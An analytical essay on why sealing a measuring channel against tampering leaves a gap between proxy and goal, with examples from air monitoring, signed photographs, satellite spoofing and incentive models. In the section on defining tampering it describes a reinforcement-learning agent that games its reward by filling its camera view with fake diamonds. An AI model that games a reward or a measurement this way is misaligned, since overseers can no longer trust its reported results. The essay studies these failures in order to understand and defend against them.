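# Why a tamper-proof measuring channel does not close the gap between proxy and goal

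## Goals, proxies and the path from the world to the report

When people cannot measure a goal directly, they often use a proxy, a measurement that stands in for it. A health ministry wants people to breathe clean air and looks at air-quality figures. A school authority wants pupils to learn and looks at test scores. Economists call the person who sets the goal and reads the figures the principal. The agent acts, and the principal rewards or punishes the agent according to the figures. An agent may be an employee, a company, a city government or an AI system.

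An agent whose income depends on a figure has a reason to falsify it, so principals protect the figure. They put seals on instruments, fit sensors that sign their readings cryptographically, or keep the scoring code on a machine the agent cannot edit. There is a simple argument that this can never be enough, because even perfect protection covers only the path from the measurement to the record. The agent can still change what the instrument measures or, where people do the measuring, influence them. Judging this argument requires distinguishing several quantities that are all called "the measurement" in everyday speech.

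### A city and its air monitor

Suppose that a national ministry pays a grant to any city whose yearly figure for fine particles stays under a limit. (Fine particles are less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs.) The city has one monitoring station. Four quantities matter:

- G, the goal: the air that all residents breathe, as an average over everyone in the city and over the whole year.
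- Q, the measured quantity: the air at the monitor's inlet, the opening through which the instrument draws its samples.
- M, the reading: the number that the instrument produces from that air.
- R, the report: the figure that the city sends to the ministry, and on which the grant depends.

Nobody knows G, because the ministry would have to put an instrument on every resident to measure it. The ministry relies instead on a chain, G → Q → M → R. The state of the city's air largely determines the air at the inlet (Q), which determines the instrument's reading (M), which determines the figure sent to the ministry (R). The channel runs from Q to R. When a person, such as a restaurant inspector, replaces the instrument, Q is what the inspector gets to see and M is the inspector's judgement.

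Some invented numbers make the chain easier to follow. In micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air, let

Q = G + d
M = Q + e
R = M

The term d is the difference between the air at the inlet and the air in the city at large, perhaps caused by a nearby park or busy road, and e is the instrument's error. If G is 90, d is −5 and e is +1, then Q is 85 and both M and R are 86, so the ministry reads a figure 4 below what residents breathe. A gap of that size does little harm as long as it stays constant, because the figure still rises and falls with the pollution in the city's air. A better report here is a lower one, but the same reasoning applies to measures such as exam results, where higher is better.

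### Observing a variable and setting it

Each arrow in the chain marks a direct cause, as defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). An arrow from X to Y means that X makes a difference to Y through some process that does not run through any other variable in the diagram. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the diagram includes. The wind, the street plan and the height of the inlet lie between G and Q, and a fuller diagram would have an arrow for each of them.

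No arrow leads directly from G to R, so everything the ministry learns about the city's air from the report has passed through the inlet and the instrument. No arrow leads from R back to G either, because editing the report does not clean the air. The ministry hopes this year's figure will lead the city council to clean up next year's air, but that slower influence depends on the council's decisions, and the council could respond in other ways.

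The encyclopedia defines intervening on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the other causal processes alone. The intervention replaces the variable's equation with the new value and deletes the arrows leading into it in the diagram. The effects then travel only forward along the remaining arrows. If a technician rigs the instrument so that it always shows 56, M = 56 replaces M = Q + e and R also becomes 56, but G and Q stay at 90 and 85.

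Observing a value of 56 is different from setting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* retells a stock philosophical example of the difference. Atmospheric pressure affects both a barometer's reading and whether storms arrive. The reading and the storms are therefore correlated, although neither causes the other, and a falling barometer is good evidence of bad weather. If someone moves the dial by hand, without regard to the pressure, doing so does not cause a storm, and the dial's position is no longer evidence about the weather.

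The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction. Pr(G | R = 56) is the probability of a given state of the city's air when the ministry observes a report of 56 that came about in the usual way. With the numbers above, such a report indicates city air of about 60. Pr(G | do(R = 56)) is the probability of the same state of the air when somebody has put 56 into the report. This second quantity equals Pr(G), what the ministry would have believed with no report, because the intervention has cut the only path by which R depended on G. A ministry learns how well its monitors track the air by observing them, usually in years when little depends on the result. Once it ties a grant to the figure, it may be reading numbers that somebody has set, and it cannot tell this from the number alone.

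### Goodhart's law

Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks adopted targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had kept the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and a property boom and bust, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

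At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated the observation as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The sentence appears in Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). By Goodhart's own account, it was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 restatement: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

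In this story, the link between the money figures and the incomes they were supposed to track broke down without any forgery, so protecting the statistics from tampering would not have saved it. Goodhart also observes that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may look away when they notice that those they regulate are manipulating the outcome. A ministry that has promised the country clean air is in that position, and has its own reasons not to send anyone to inspect the inlet.

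Goodhart's law began as a joke at a conference, and that version is too imprecise to reason with. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy because of optimization, and they distinguish four ways this can happen. They note that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, because nobody had formally laid out the older formulations.

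Regressional Goodhart results from noise, because selecting for a good score on an imperfect proxy also selects for luck. If the ministry awards a prize to the city with the lowest pollution figure in the country, the winner probably does have clean air. But it probably also has an inlet in a favourable spot or an instrument that read low that year, so its residents breathe worse air than the figure suggests.

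Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy reaches values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. If the inlet is on a hill, the air there and the air in the streets improve or worsen together on most days. Yet some of the year's lowest readings may come on still winter days, when a layer of warm air traps smoke in the streets below the inlet. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. They consider extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

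Causal Goodhart comes from an intervention by the principal. The ministry notices that stations in green surroundings report low figures, plants trees around every station, and receives lower figures from cities whose air has hardly changed.

In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different aims from the principal causes the collapse. For example, a city that wants the grant sends a truck to spray water on the street beside the inlet.

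These categories overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge. They use the term "cobra effect" for cases in which a principal pays by the metric and the agent then games it. The name comes from a "supposed" episode in colonial India, in which the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The agent may use any of the causal routes that the principal could have used by mistake. Planting trees around the station is therefore a causal failure if the ministry does it in good faith, and an adversarial one if the city does it to get the grant, though the air at the inlet is the same either way. The four terms remain in use. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), a paper about teams of AI agents that do research, cites them as a way to separate the benign drift of a proxy from optimization that targets the gap.

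### Three ways to a better figure

If the city with a report of 86 needs 56 to get its grant, it can clean the air throughout the city, clean only the air around the inlet, or change the reported number.

| What the city does | G | Q | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 85 | 86 | 86 |
| Cleans the city | 60 | 55 | 56 | 56 |
| Cleans the air around the inlet | 90 | 55 | 56 | 56 |
| Changes the number | 90 | 85 | 86 | 56 |

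The council cleans the city by closing a coal plant or replacing its old buses, as the ministry hoped it would. G falls by 30, and the improvement carries through every step of the chain to the report.

When the council cleans the air around the inlet, it intervenes on Q. The reading and the report improve just as much, but the residents notice no difference. Manheim and Garrabrant call this pattern intermediary intervention, in which someone acts on a variable between the goal and the metric, which can raise the metric without affecting the goal. A possible example comes from Delhi, where an opposition party alleged in November 2026 that somebody was sprinkling the city's monitoring stations with water to manipulate the readings, according to the Hindustan Times article *AAP alleges AQI data manipulation in Delhi* (2026). The accusation came from a political rival and does not prove that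 this happened. An upstream action is one that improves the report through an intact channel without serving the goal, and it is called upstream because it takes place before the air reaches the instrument.

Channel tampering changes the number by interfering with the channel. An official can type 56 into the form, which gives the last row of the table, or a technician can rig the instrument so that M is 56 too. Manheim and Garrabrant call setting the metric directly metric manipulation, and the typed number is a clear case of it. The rigged instrument better fits what they call intermediary intervention, because M lies between G and R. Their distinction therefore differs from the one that matters for protecting a channel, which is between the channel and the world outside it.

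The ministry sees only the last column, where three very different years produce the same 56. Watching the figure over time does not help much either. The water truck is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a soft intervention, one that influences a variable without breaking the arrows that lead into it. If the truck always takes 30 off Q, then Q still follows the city's air. When G worsens from 90 to 100, the report climbs from 56 to 66, and an analyst who checks whether the figure responds to traffic and weather will find that it does. A forger who subtracts 30 from every true reading gets the same series. The forger and the truck driver interfere at different places, and whether a seal stops interference depends on where it happens.

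One can split the gap between the report and the goal accordingly:

R − G = (R − M) + (M − Q) + (Q − G)

The typed-in 56 makes a gap of 34, of which 30 is in the term R − M. The water truck also makes a gap of 34, but there R − M is zero, M − Q is the instrument's usual error of 1, and Q − G has gone from −5 to −35. A sealed channel is one that nobody can alter undetected, so the report is always what the intact instrument produced. It keeps R − M at zero and M − Q at the instrument's usual error, but it places no limit on Q − G. If a city that used to type in its figures is given a sealed channel and does nothing else, the gap shrinks from 34 to 4. If it hires a water truck, the gap is 34 again, even though every reading is genuine. Once the channel is sealed, the remaining gap between R and G depends on how far an agent can move Q away from G, and on whether an agent who has lost access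 to the channel will make the effort to do so.

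## What a sealed channel guarantees and what it assumes

Sealed channels rely mainly on authentication, which is proof, usually cryptographic, that data came from a given source and that nobody has altered them. Arms-control inspectors need it because their instruments may be inside another country's weapons facilities. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, separates assurances about the data from an assurance about the equipment. The first are that the data came from the specified device, that the device collected them in the agreed time window, and that nobody altered them afterwards. The second is that the hardware and software accurately report the state of whatever they monitor.

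Cryptography can deliver the assurances about the data. It cannot fully deliver the one about the equipment, and engineers often settle for something they can check, namely that the device runs the code its designers intended. For the city's air monitor, the guarantee then has four parts:

- Origin: the figure came from this monitor.
- Integrity: nobody changed the figure after the monitor produced it.
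- Freshness: the figure is today's, and not a copy from a clean day last spring.
- Intended code: the monitor runs the approved program, and not a version that subtracts 30.

A digital signature shows where a file came from and that it has not changed since it was signed. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (Vilesov, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for a camera, and an air monitor can use the same one. The maker generates a private key, which is a secret number that stays in the device, and a matching public key that anyone may have. For each file, the device computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes if anything in the file changes, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. Only the holder of the private key can make the signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the file. A trusted authority vouches that the public key belongs to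 that maker.

An old signed file still passes the signature check, so the device must also show that the reading is new. It does this by signing the reading together with either the time or a random number the recipient has just sent. In a step called attestation, the device shows which code it runs by signing a hash of its software, and the recipient compares this with the hash of the approved version.

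All four parts apply inside the device or after the data leaves it. In the chain from G to R, they keep R equal to M and protect the program that computes M. They do not protect the physical step from Q to M, in which air, light or radio waves act on the sensor. A perfectly sealed channel would protect that step too, so a device can pass every cryptographic check without being perfectly sealed.

### The assumption behind signed treaty data

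Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, considered two countries that have signed a treaty but distrust each other. The host has the instruments on its soil, and the monitor reads their data to check whether the host is complying. Either side might forge data, the host to hide a violation or the monitor to invent one, so outside arbiters need to be able to detect forgeries.

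Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed the solution over nearly two decades. It links two or more authentication channels in series. Each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody needs to keep data secret from anyone else, and every participant would have to collude to produce an undetectable forgery. Simmons concluded that trustworthy treaty verification now had a complete technical solution.

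That conclusion depends on Simmons's opening assumption that a system for acquiring the data already exists and that the opportunities for deception "lie only in the manipulation of the data itself", such as by forging, modifying or retransmitting it. Within that limit, the result holds even if both countries are deceitful. But a host country that muffles a nuclear explosion before the shock reaches the seismometer has not manipulated any data, so the scheme would authenticate the faint signal.

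The international network that listens for nuclear tests secures its measuring channel and also checks the signals themselves. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes this as a two-factor approach. The first factor is ordinary security. Equipment sits in locked vaults with intrusion switches, and the data are signed. If a signature fails, the data centre leaves that data out of its search for events. The second factor is geophysical. Analysts watch each station's background signal for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. This comparison can show that a station's record doesn't fit what the others picked up at the same time, even if its signature is valid.

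### A trusted sensor for untrusted drivers

*Combating Software and Sybil Attacks to Data Integrity in Crowd-Sourced Embedded Systems* (Dua, Bulusu and colleagues, 2014) deals with sensors that are carried around by the people who might cheat, unlike treaty instruments, which stand in vaults. Its example is Waze, a navigation app that works out where traffic is slow from the positions that users' phones report. A user who wants a quiet street can edit the app to send false positions, or mount a Sybil attack by running many simulated phones on one computer. Either way, the street looks congested and other drivers avoid it.

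Their answer was a separate sensing device that connects to the phone and combines a small sensor board with a Trusted Platform Module, a tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and makes signatures. The board keeps its program in read-only memory, separate from its data, so data sent by an attacker cannot run as code. The team also permanently disabled the radio and every usual way of reprogramming the board, leaving only an encrypted Bluetooth link. The chip attests to the version of the device's software at the request of the online service that collects the data, and then signs every set of readings. Computing a signature took 1.7 seconds. The team estimated that the batteries would last more than 80 days with a temperature reading every 30 seconds.

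The phone remains a weak point, because it may save energy by forwarding only an average of the readings, and a dishonest owner can make it send a false one. The service therefore requests the signed readings behind randomly chosen averages and recalculates those averages. If the phone falsifies a share p of its averages and the service checks a share q, each average exposes the fraud with probability pq, and the service can expect to receive 1/(pq) averages before it finds the fraud. If every average is false and the service checks one in five, the expected number is five. In the team's experiments, checking a fifth of the averages exposed a dishonest owner's phone within its first six false ones.

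The engineering is careful, and so is the paper's account of its limits. Under the heading "Threats not Addressed", it lists attacks that drain the battery or block the data, leaks of confidential data, loss of participants' privacy, and attacks on the chip itself. (Someone had extracted a key from an obsolete chip of this type, but it took about six months and some $200,000 worth of equipment.) A phone that drops messages also belongs on this list. Signatures authenticate only the data that arrive, so a cheat may just leave out the data from bad days.

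The list also includes "physical data poisoning", in which a participant alters the phenomenon that the device senses. For example, a group of drivers can agree to drive slowly to make a road look congested. Their devices report true positions and speeds and sign them correctly, and the service sends other drivers down another road because of these reports.

Dua and colleagues reply that their device at least forces a cheat to tamper with the physical world, when editing software used to be enough. They believe this makes poisoning much less likely. That is plausible for traffic, because one person with a computer can simulate a thousand phones in an afternoon, while a slow convoy takes many cars and willing drivers. The argument is weaker for an air monitor, because spraying water near an inlet may be no harder than rewriting the monitor's software. How much the added difficulty deters an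 agent also depends on what the agent stands to gain.

### Valid signatures, false conclusions

Signed photographs have the same weakness. A standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), backed by companies such as Adobe and Microsoft, specifies how to attach a signed record of a picture's origin and editing history. Vilesov and colleagues generated an image with AI, then photographed it with an app that implements the standard. The signature verified because a camera had taken the photograph and nobody had altered it since.

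Looking closely at such pictures does not help much. Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025), in *Scoop*, call the trick a recapture attack. To test whether people notice it, they showed 43 adults 16 photographs, half of real scenes and half of pictures on a screen. They report that participants classified 50.15% correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

An attacker who photographs a screen leaves the camera alone and changes what is in front of it. Another attack feeds a fake video stream into the device behind the lens. *Signing Right Away* (2025) points out that signing software will sign this stream too, because it cannot verify that the pixels it receives came from the camera's sensor. Better hardware between the sensor and the signature can fix that flaw in the channel, but it does not stop the photographed screen, because those pixels did come from the sensor.

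Supporters of the standard acknowledge this. Microsoft co-founded the coalition, and its researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a picture can mislead even when its provenance record passes every check. How much viewers should believe a picture depends on how much they trust whoever signed it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature ties the metadata to a particular key and certifies that nobody has modified it since signing, but does not establish whether the metadata is true.

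In satellite navigation, an attacker can exploit the timing of genuine messages. A receiver calculates its position from its distances to at least four satellites. It gets each distance by comparing when the signal left the satellite, which the message states, with when it arrived. Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo system has offered a service, OSNMA, that lets receivers check that a navigation message came from Galileo and that nobody modified it. This check cannot cover the arrival time, because the message has already left the satellite by then.

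In *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022), Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues describe a spoofer they built for less than $1,500 that exploits this gap. It picks up the genuine signals near the victim, delays each satellite's signal by a calculated amount and relays it to the receiver. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a signal that arrives a microsecond late makes its satellite seem 300 metres further away. Delaying the signals by different amounts shifts the computed position, while delaying them all equally does not. The team moved a receiver's computed position by almost 4,000 kilometres without altering any messages.

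The receivers in that experiment did not check signatures, because commercial receivers could not yet do so. The experiment therefore showed that the attack needs no forged messages, but it did not test the attack against working authentication. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) cites a test in which another team replayed signals in real time to a receiver that did use OSNMA, keeping the delay under 30 seconds to satisfy its timing check. A check that tolerates 30 seconds will catch a day-old message but cannot detect delays of a few microseconds, which are enough to move a position by a kilometre.

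A relay of this kind leaves the satellites and the receiver unchanged but alters the radio waves that reach the antenna. Those waves are part of the outside world for the receiver's electronics. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) lists OSNMA as authenticating data but not ranging, the measurement of distance, and states that the service does not by itself guarantee the authenticity of a computed position. Two planned services should also authenticate the ranging signals. *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, from the EU's space programme agency (EUSPA), states that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing but makes it significantly harder.

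An attacker can also exploit the physics of the sensor. Sound at the right frequency can make the accelerometer in a motionless phone register movement. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on a car's antilock brakes, which use magnetic sensors to measure how fast each wheel turns. An attacker with a magnetic transmitter near a wheel can drown out or cancel the true signal and replace it with a false one. In the paper's simulation, a car brakes on ice, the sensor at the right rear wheel gives too low a speed, and the car skids off the road.

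Nobody has opened the sensor or touched its software. The attacker has not slowed the wheel either, so the measured quantity Q is unchanged, but the reading M is wrong. This is channel tampering, even though the attacker acts from outside the device. A chip that signed the reading would be signing a false number, and Shoukry and colleagues stress that no digital security applied afterward can repair a signal altered before the sensor digitized it.

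Their defence relies on the physics of active sensors, such as radar, which send out energy and measure what comes back. Such a sensor can change its own signal at random moments and check that the response changes with it. An attacker's equipment needs time to react, and the delay reveals the attack. A thermometer cannot do this because it only receives. Where the method works, it secures some of the step from Q to M that signatures leave open, but it assumes a "Trusted Measured Entity", meaning that nobody has compromised the thing the sensor measures. The paper's examples are aircraft engines and hearts, which are hard to get at. The air around a monitor in a public street is easy to get at, especially for the city being assessed.

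### Where the channel ends

So far the wheel sensor counts as a case of channel tampering and the slow drivers as a case of upstream action. That classification depends on what one takes Q to be. The magnetic field at the wheel sensor really was what the sensor registered. If Q is the field, the sensor worked perfectly and the attacker changed the world. If Q is the speed of the wheel, the attacker corrupted the reading. The other cases leave the same choice:

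| Case | What the device got right | What the recipient wrongly concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who agree to go slowly | The speed of their cars | Heavy traffic is blocking the street |
| Photographed screen | The light that entered the lens | The scene took place in front of the camera |
| Delayed satellite signals | The messages and when they reached the antenna | The receiver is at the computed position |
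| Magnetic interference | The field at the sensor | The wheel is turning slowly |

If we draw the channel's boundary close enough to the electronics, hardly any sensor is ever at fault, but if we draw it far enough out, all of these deceptions count as tampering.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem while defining tampering for AI agents that learn from rewards. In their model, a program called the reward function computes the agent's reward. It has no direct access to the state of the world and works from an observation, such as a camera image. They write the observation as

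O = O(S; Θ)

Here S stands for the features of the world that matter to the task, and Θ describes how those features show up in the observation. Θ includes the camera's angle and anything covering the lens. Some variation in Θ is harmless, as when a robot turns its head. The agent tampers with the input when it pushes Θ outside the range the designers intended.

In the paper's example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. It earns reward for diamonds in a goal area and loses reward for rocks, and the reward function counts whatever appears in a view of four squares. One square adds a fake diamond to that view each time the agent visits it, which the paper likens to taping a picture over part of the camera lens. The agent can fill its view with four fake diamonds, walk to the goal area and collect the highest possible reward without moving a real diamond. In doing so, it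 changes Θ without improving S.

Everitt and colleagues explain why letting S be the complete state of the world would not work. The camera often just shows whatever is in front of it, and that stays true when an agent holds up a picture. Let W be the complete state and f the camera's response to it, so that O = f(W). The picture is part of W, so holding it up changes W but not f, and a test for changes in f detects nothing. The picture counts as interference only after somebody has divided W into the features that matter, S, and the conditions under which they appear, Θ.

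Tampering in this sense covers more than channel tampering. A city that sprays water at the inlet leaves the monitor intact but changes how the city's air shows up in the reading, which is input tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it. They treat input tampering as a kind of gaming, in which an agent gets reward from a badly specified reward function without doing the intended task. An agent that split one diamond in two to be rewarded twice would be gaming without tampering, because the camera would show the pieces as they are and the fault would lie in the rule for counting them.

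Anyone who promises integrity must therefore choose which relation to protect. On a narrow definition, a channel has integrity if f and everything after it stay as designed, so that the report accurately reflects whatever reached the sensor. Engineers can achieve this, or come close, and they can check it without knowing anything about the scene, by inspecting the device, feeding it test inputs and verifying its signatures. But everything in the middle column of the table satisfies this definition, or can be made to by a choice of Q, and the conclusions in the right-hand column are still false.

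On a wide definition of integrity, the report must also stand in the intended relation to S, and a picture in front of the camera breaks that relation. To certify integrity in this sense, somebody has to find out whether the lens is facing a lighthouse or a picture of one, which is what the viewer wanted to learn from the photograph. This relation is also harder to test than a reward function. Everitt and colleagues note that one can give a reward function any input and see what it returns, whereas the relation between the world and the observation takes a state of the world as its input.

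The two definitions are easy to confuse. Dua and colleagues ask how a service can trust that data are "a true representation of the real-world phenomenon being sensed". Even when drivers collude, their device solves this problem if the phenomenon is the speed of certain cars, but not if it is congestion.

The dilemma is less strict than it looks, because ruling out one particular deception takes much less knowledge than establishing the whole truth. It is easier to tell whether a camera is facing a flat surface than whether it is facing a lighthouse. Liu and colleagues check for flat surfaces with a sensor that times reflected light to measure the distance to each part of the scene. Their software compares these distances with the depth that a machine-learning model infers from the picture alone. If the camera is filming a lighthouse on a television, the model infers a deep scene but the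 sensor measures a flat one, and the software warns the viewer. On an iPhone 14 Pro, the method caught 94.81% of recaptures, with a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. On a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus, which has a different kind of depth sensor, it caught 74.03%, with a false-alarm rate of 17.78%.

Such a check adds one fact to what the channel verifies, and attackers can then try to fake that fact. Liu and colleagues did not set out to detect three-dimensional displays or life-size printed models. In *Chimera*, Park, Vilesov and colleagues made signed fake photographs that get past detectors of recaptured images. *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection* (2026) reports attacks on detectors that use infrared light, and proposes a replacement that estimates depth from the two slightly different views inside a modern phone's image sensor. The replacement caught every recaptured image its designers tried and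 rejected no genuine ones. But a depth sensor still has its own O(S; Θ), and Vilesov and colleagues observe that fooling a camera with two lenses amounts to building it a virtual-reality headset.

A flat scene also doesn't prove that the photographer meant to deceive. People photograph paintings, murals and documents for honest reasons, and a camera that blocked flat scenes would block those pictures too. Vilesov and colleagues suggest labelling each picture as flat or three-dimensional and letting the viewer judge whether it misleads. A signed photograph of a screen is good evidence of what was on the screen but poor evidence that there was a lighthouse, and the camera has no information about which of these the viewer wants to know.

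## The argument that pressure moves upstream, premise by premise

The argument against relying on a sealed channel has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent chooses whatever raises the report (R) most cheaply.
2. Sealing removes only those actions that change R without changing the measured quantity (Q) or the human judge.
3. At least one of the remaining actions raises R more cheaply than serving the goal (G) does.
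4. Therefore the agent takes that action, and a gap remains between R and G.

The argument concludes only that a gap remains, and that gap may be much smaller than before. The premises alone do not show that there is displacement, meaning that sealing the channel makes the agent do more upstream than it used to. Suppose a city edits its pollution figures and also sprays water at its monitor's inlet on ten days a year. If the ministry seals the monitor and the city still sprays on ten days, a gap remains but nothing has moved upstream. Displacement occurs if the city sprays on more days, say fifty, to make up for the lost edits.

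Premise 2 needs the least discussion. If integrity has its narrow meaning, the premise is true almost by definition, since the spraying happens in front of the inlet. But a guarantee about the channel can sound much wider than it is. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a framework for managing personal AI assistants, contains a bound on what it calls gaming. A principal checks the assistant's claims in several independent ways, and check k catches a false claim with probability s_k. A false claim survives only if every check misses it, so the share of claims that can be profitably false is at most

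(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_K)

Three checks that each catch half of the false claims leave at most one in eight undetected, and a single perfect check leaves none. But this bound counts only undetected false claims as gaming. A city that sprays its inlet and then sends in the true reading makes no false claim, so it can manipulate its readings all year while the bound stays at zero. The paper acknowledges this problem, warning that an agent's claims and the principal's value diverge once optimization finds the gap between the metric and that value.

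### A city with three options

A small model shows when displacement follows and when it does not. To keep the signs simple, let R now stand for the improvement in the city's reported figure, so that a larger R is better, and let G stand for the improvement in the air that residents breathe. The city can raise R in three ways:

R = e + u + t

Here e is honest effort, such as replacing old buses; u is upstream action, such as spraying the inlet; and t is tampering, such as typing in a better number. (Earlier, e stood for the instrument's error, which this model leaves out.) Each unit of e, u or t adds one to the report, but only honest effort improves the city's air.

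Each action becomes harder as the city does more of it. The first buses to go are the dirtiest, and a few altered readings attract less attention than a hundred. Let the costs be

e²/2α for honest effort, u²/2β for upstream action and t²/2γ for tampering.

With these costs, the next unit of honest effort costs e/α when the city is already exerting e. A city that receives 1 for every unit of R will therefore raise e until e/α = 1, which means e = α. So α, β and γ are the amounts of each action that the city would choose at a bonus of 1, and a larger value means an easier action. Let α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 7, which are invented values that make tampering the easiest action and honest effort the hardest.

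If the ministry pays a fixed bonus of 1 per unit, the city chooses 1 unit of honest effort, 2 of upstream action and 7 of tampering. It reports an improvement of 10, and its residents get 1. Now the ministry seals the channel, so that t = 0. The city still chooses e = 1 and u = 2, because those choices depend only on the bonus and their own costs, which sealing doesn't change. The reported improvement falls to 3, and the gap between R and G falls from 9 to 2. The argument's conclusion holds, since a gap of 2 remains, but sealing has displaced no tampering into upstream action.

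That result depends on an implicit assumption in the cost formula that doing more of one action does not make the others harder. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, a survey of the economics of incentives, makes the same assumption and warns that it rules out a potentially important case, in which actions compete for the agent's attention. Such competition is likely in a city where the same four people in the environment office would have to plan the bus purchases, book the water truck and doctor the spreadsheet.

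We can model competition among the three activities by adding a further cost of (e + u + t)²/20 for their total. With the bonus raised to 2, the city again starts at e = 1, u = 2 and t = 7. Sealing the channel frees the time the office spent on tampering, and the city moves to e = 1.54 and u = 3.08. Upstream action and honest effort have each grown by about half, although the bonus stayed at 2.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study this setting in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which led economists to think of incentives as directing attention between tasks as well as increasing effort. They point out that a principal can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for competing tasks. Sealing a channel does the latter. It removes the gains from tampering, which encourages every other way of raising the report, good and bad.

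### Targets

The ministry's grant paid a lump sum to any city that met a limit, rather than a rate per unit. Suppose the city needs R = 10 and wants to get there as cheaply as possible. In the cheapest mix, the next unit costs the same whichever action supplies it, since otherwise the city could save money by shifting units from one action to another. That again gives 1, 2 and 7, at a total cost of 5.

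After sealing, the city has to get all 10 units from honest effort and upstream action. It chooses e = 3.33 and u = 6.67, and its cost rises to 16.67. The displacement is large, since upstream action has more than tripled, but honest effort has more than tripled too, and residents breathe cleaner air than before.

Whether they are better off overall depends on what the upstream action does to them. Spraying one street may be merely useless. Diverting lorries from the monitor's street into a residential district lowers the report and makes most people's air worse. Let each unit of u harm the goal by h, so that G = e − hu. Under the target,

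G = 10(α − hβ)/(α + β + γ)

where sealing sets γ to zero. With the numbers above, G is 1 − 2h before sealing and 3.33 times that afterwards. If h is 0.25, sealing raises G from 0.5 to 1.67. If h is 1, G was already negative, and sealing takes it from −1 to −3.33. Sealing helps when h is below 0.5 and does harm when h is above it. The dividing line is α/β, so it does not depend on how much tampering there was. The amount of earlier tampering determines only how large the gain or the loss will be.

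Nothing keeps h below that line, because the city minimizes only its own costs, and these don't include the harm to residents. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which argues for limits on how hard anyone optimizes general-purpose AI systems, says that when a proxy omits features that matter to the goal, optimization can degrade those features by an arbitrarily large amount for an arbitrarily small gain in the proxy. In the model, this extreme case means that h has no upper limit.

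Sealing the monitor might itself make upstream action harder. A fence may keep away a water truck as well as a technician, in which case sealing reduces β along with γ, and premise 2 is too pessimistic. But to keep upstream action at 2 under the target, the fence would have to reduce β from 2 to 0.25, making any given amount of spraying eight times as expensive. A fence that only doubled the cost would leave the city doing 5 units of honest effort and 5 of upstream action.

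Unlike a bonus, a target can also lead the city to give up. Suppose the grant is worth 10. Before sealing, the city spent 5 to get it and came out ahead. After sealing, it would have to spend 16.67, so it does nothing, and the one unit of honest effort disappears along with the tampering. A ministry that set its limit when forgery was easy may have chosen a number that no city can afford to reach honestly, or even semi-honestly, and it will find this out only after sealing.

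### When the principal chooses the bonus

So far the ministry has kept its reward fixed. A sensible ministry would tie a small reward to a report that anyone can forge and a larger one to a report that is better protected. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote that if manipulating a measure wastes resources, the best incentive balances that waste against the genuine work the incentive also encourages.

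Let the bonus be b per unit. The city then chooses e = αb, u = βb and t = γb. Suppose upstream action is useless but harmless (h = 0), and count the surplus as the value of the cleaner air minus the city's costs. The bonus itself drops out of this sum because it only moves money from the ministry to the city. The surplus is

αb − ½(α + β + γ)b²

and it is largest when

b = α/(α + β + γ)

Before sealing, the best bonus is 0.1, and the surplus is 0.05. Sealing raises the best bonus to 0.33 and the surplus to 0.17. If the ministry could reward honest effort directly, it would pay a bonus of 1 and get a surplus of 0.5. The following table compares this case with the earlier ones with separate costs.

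| Reward | Channel | Honest effort (e) | Upstream action (u) | Tampering (t) | Report (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 1 | Open | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Bonus of 1 | Sealed | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Target of 10 | Open | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Target of 10 | Sealed | 3.33 | 6.67 | 0 | 10 |
| Best bonus (0.1) | Open | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Best bonus (0.33) | Sealed | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

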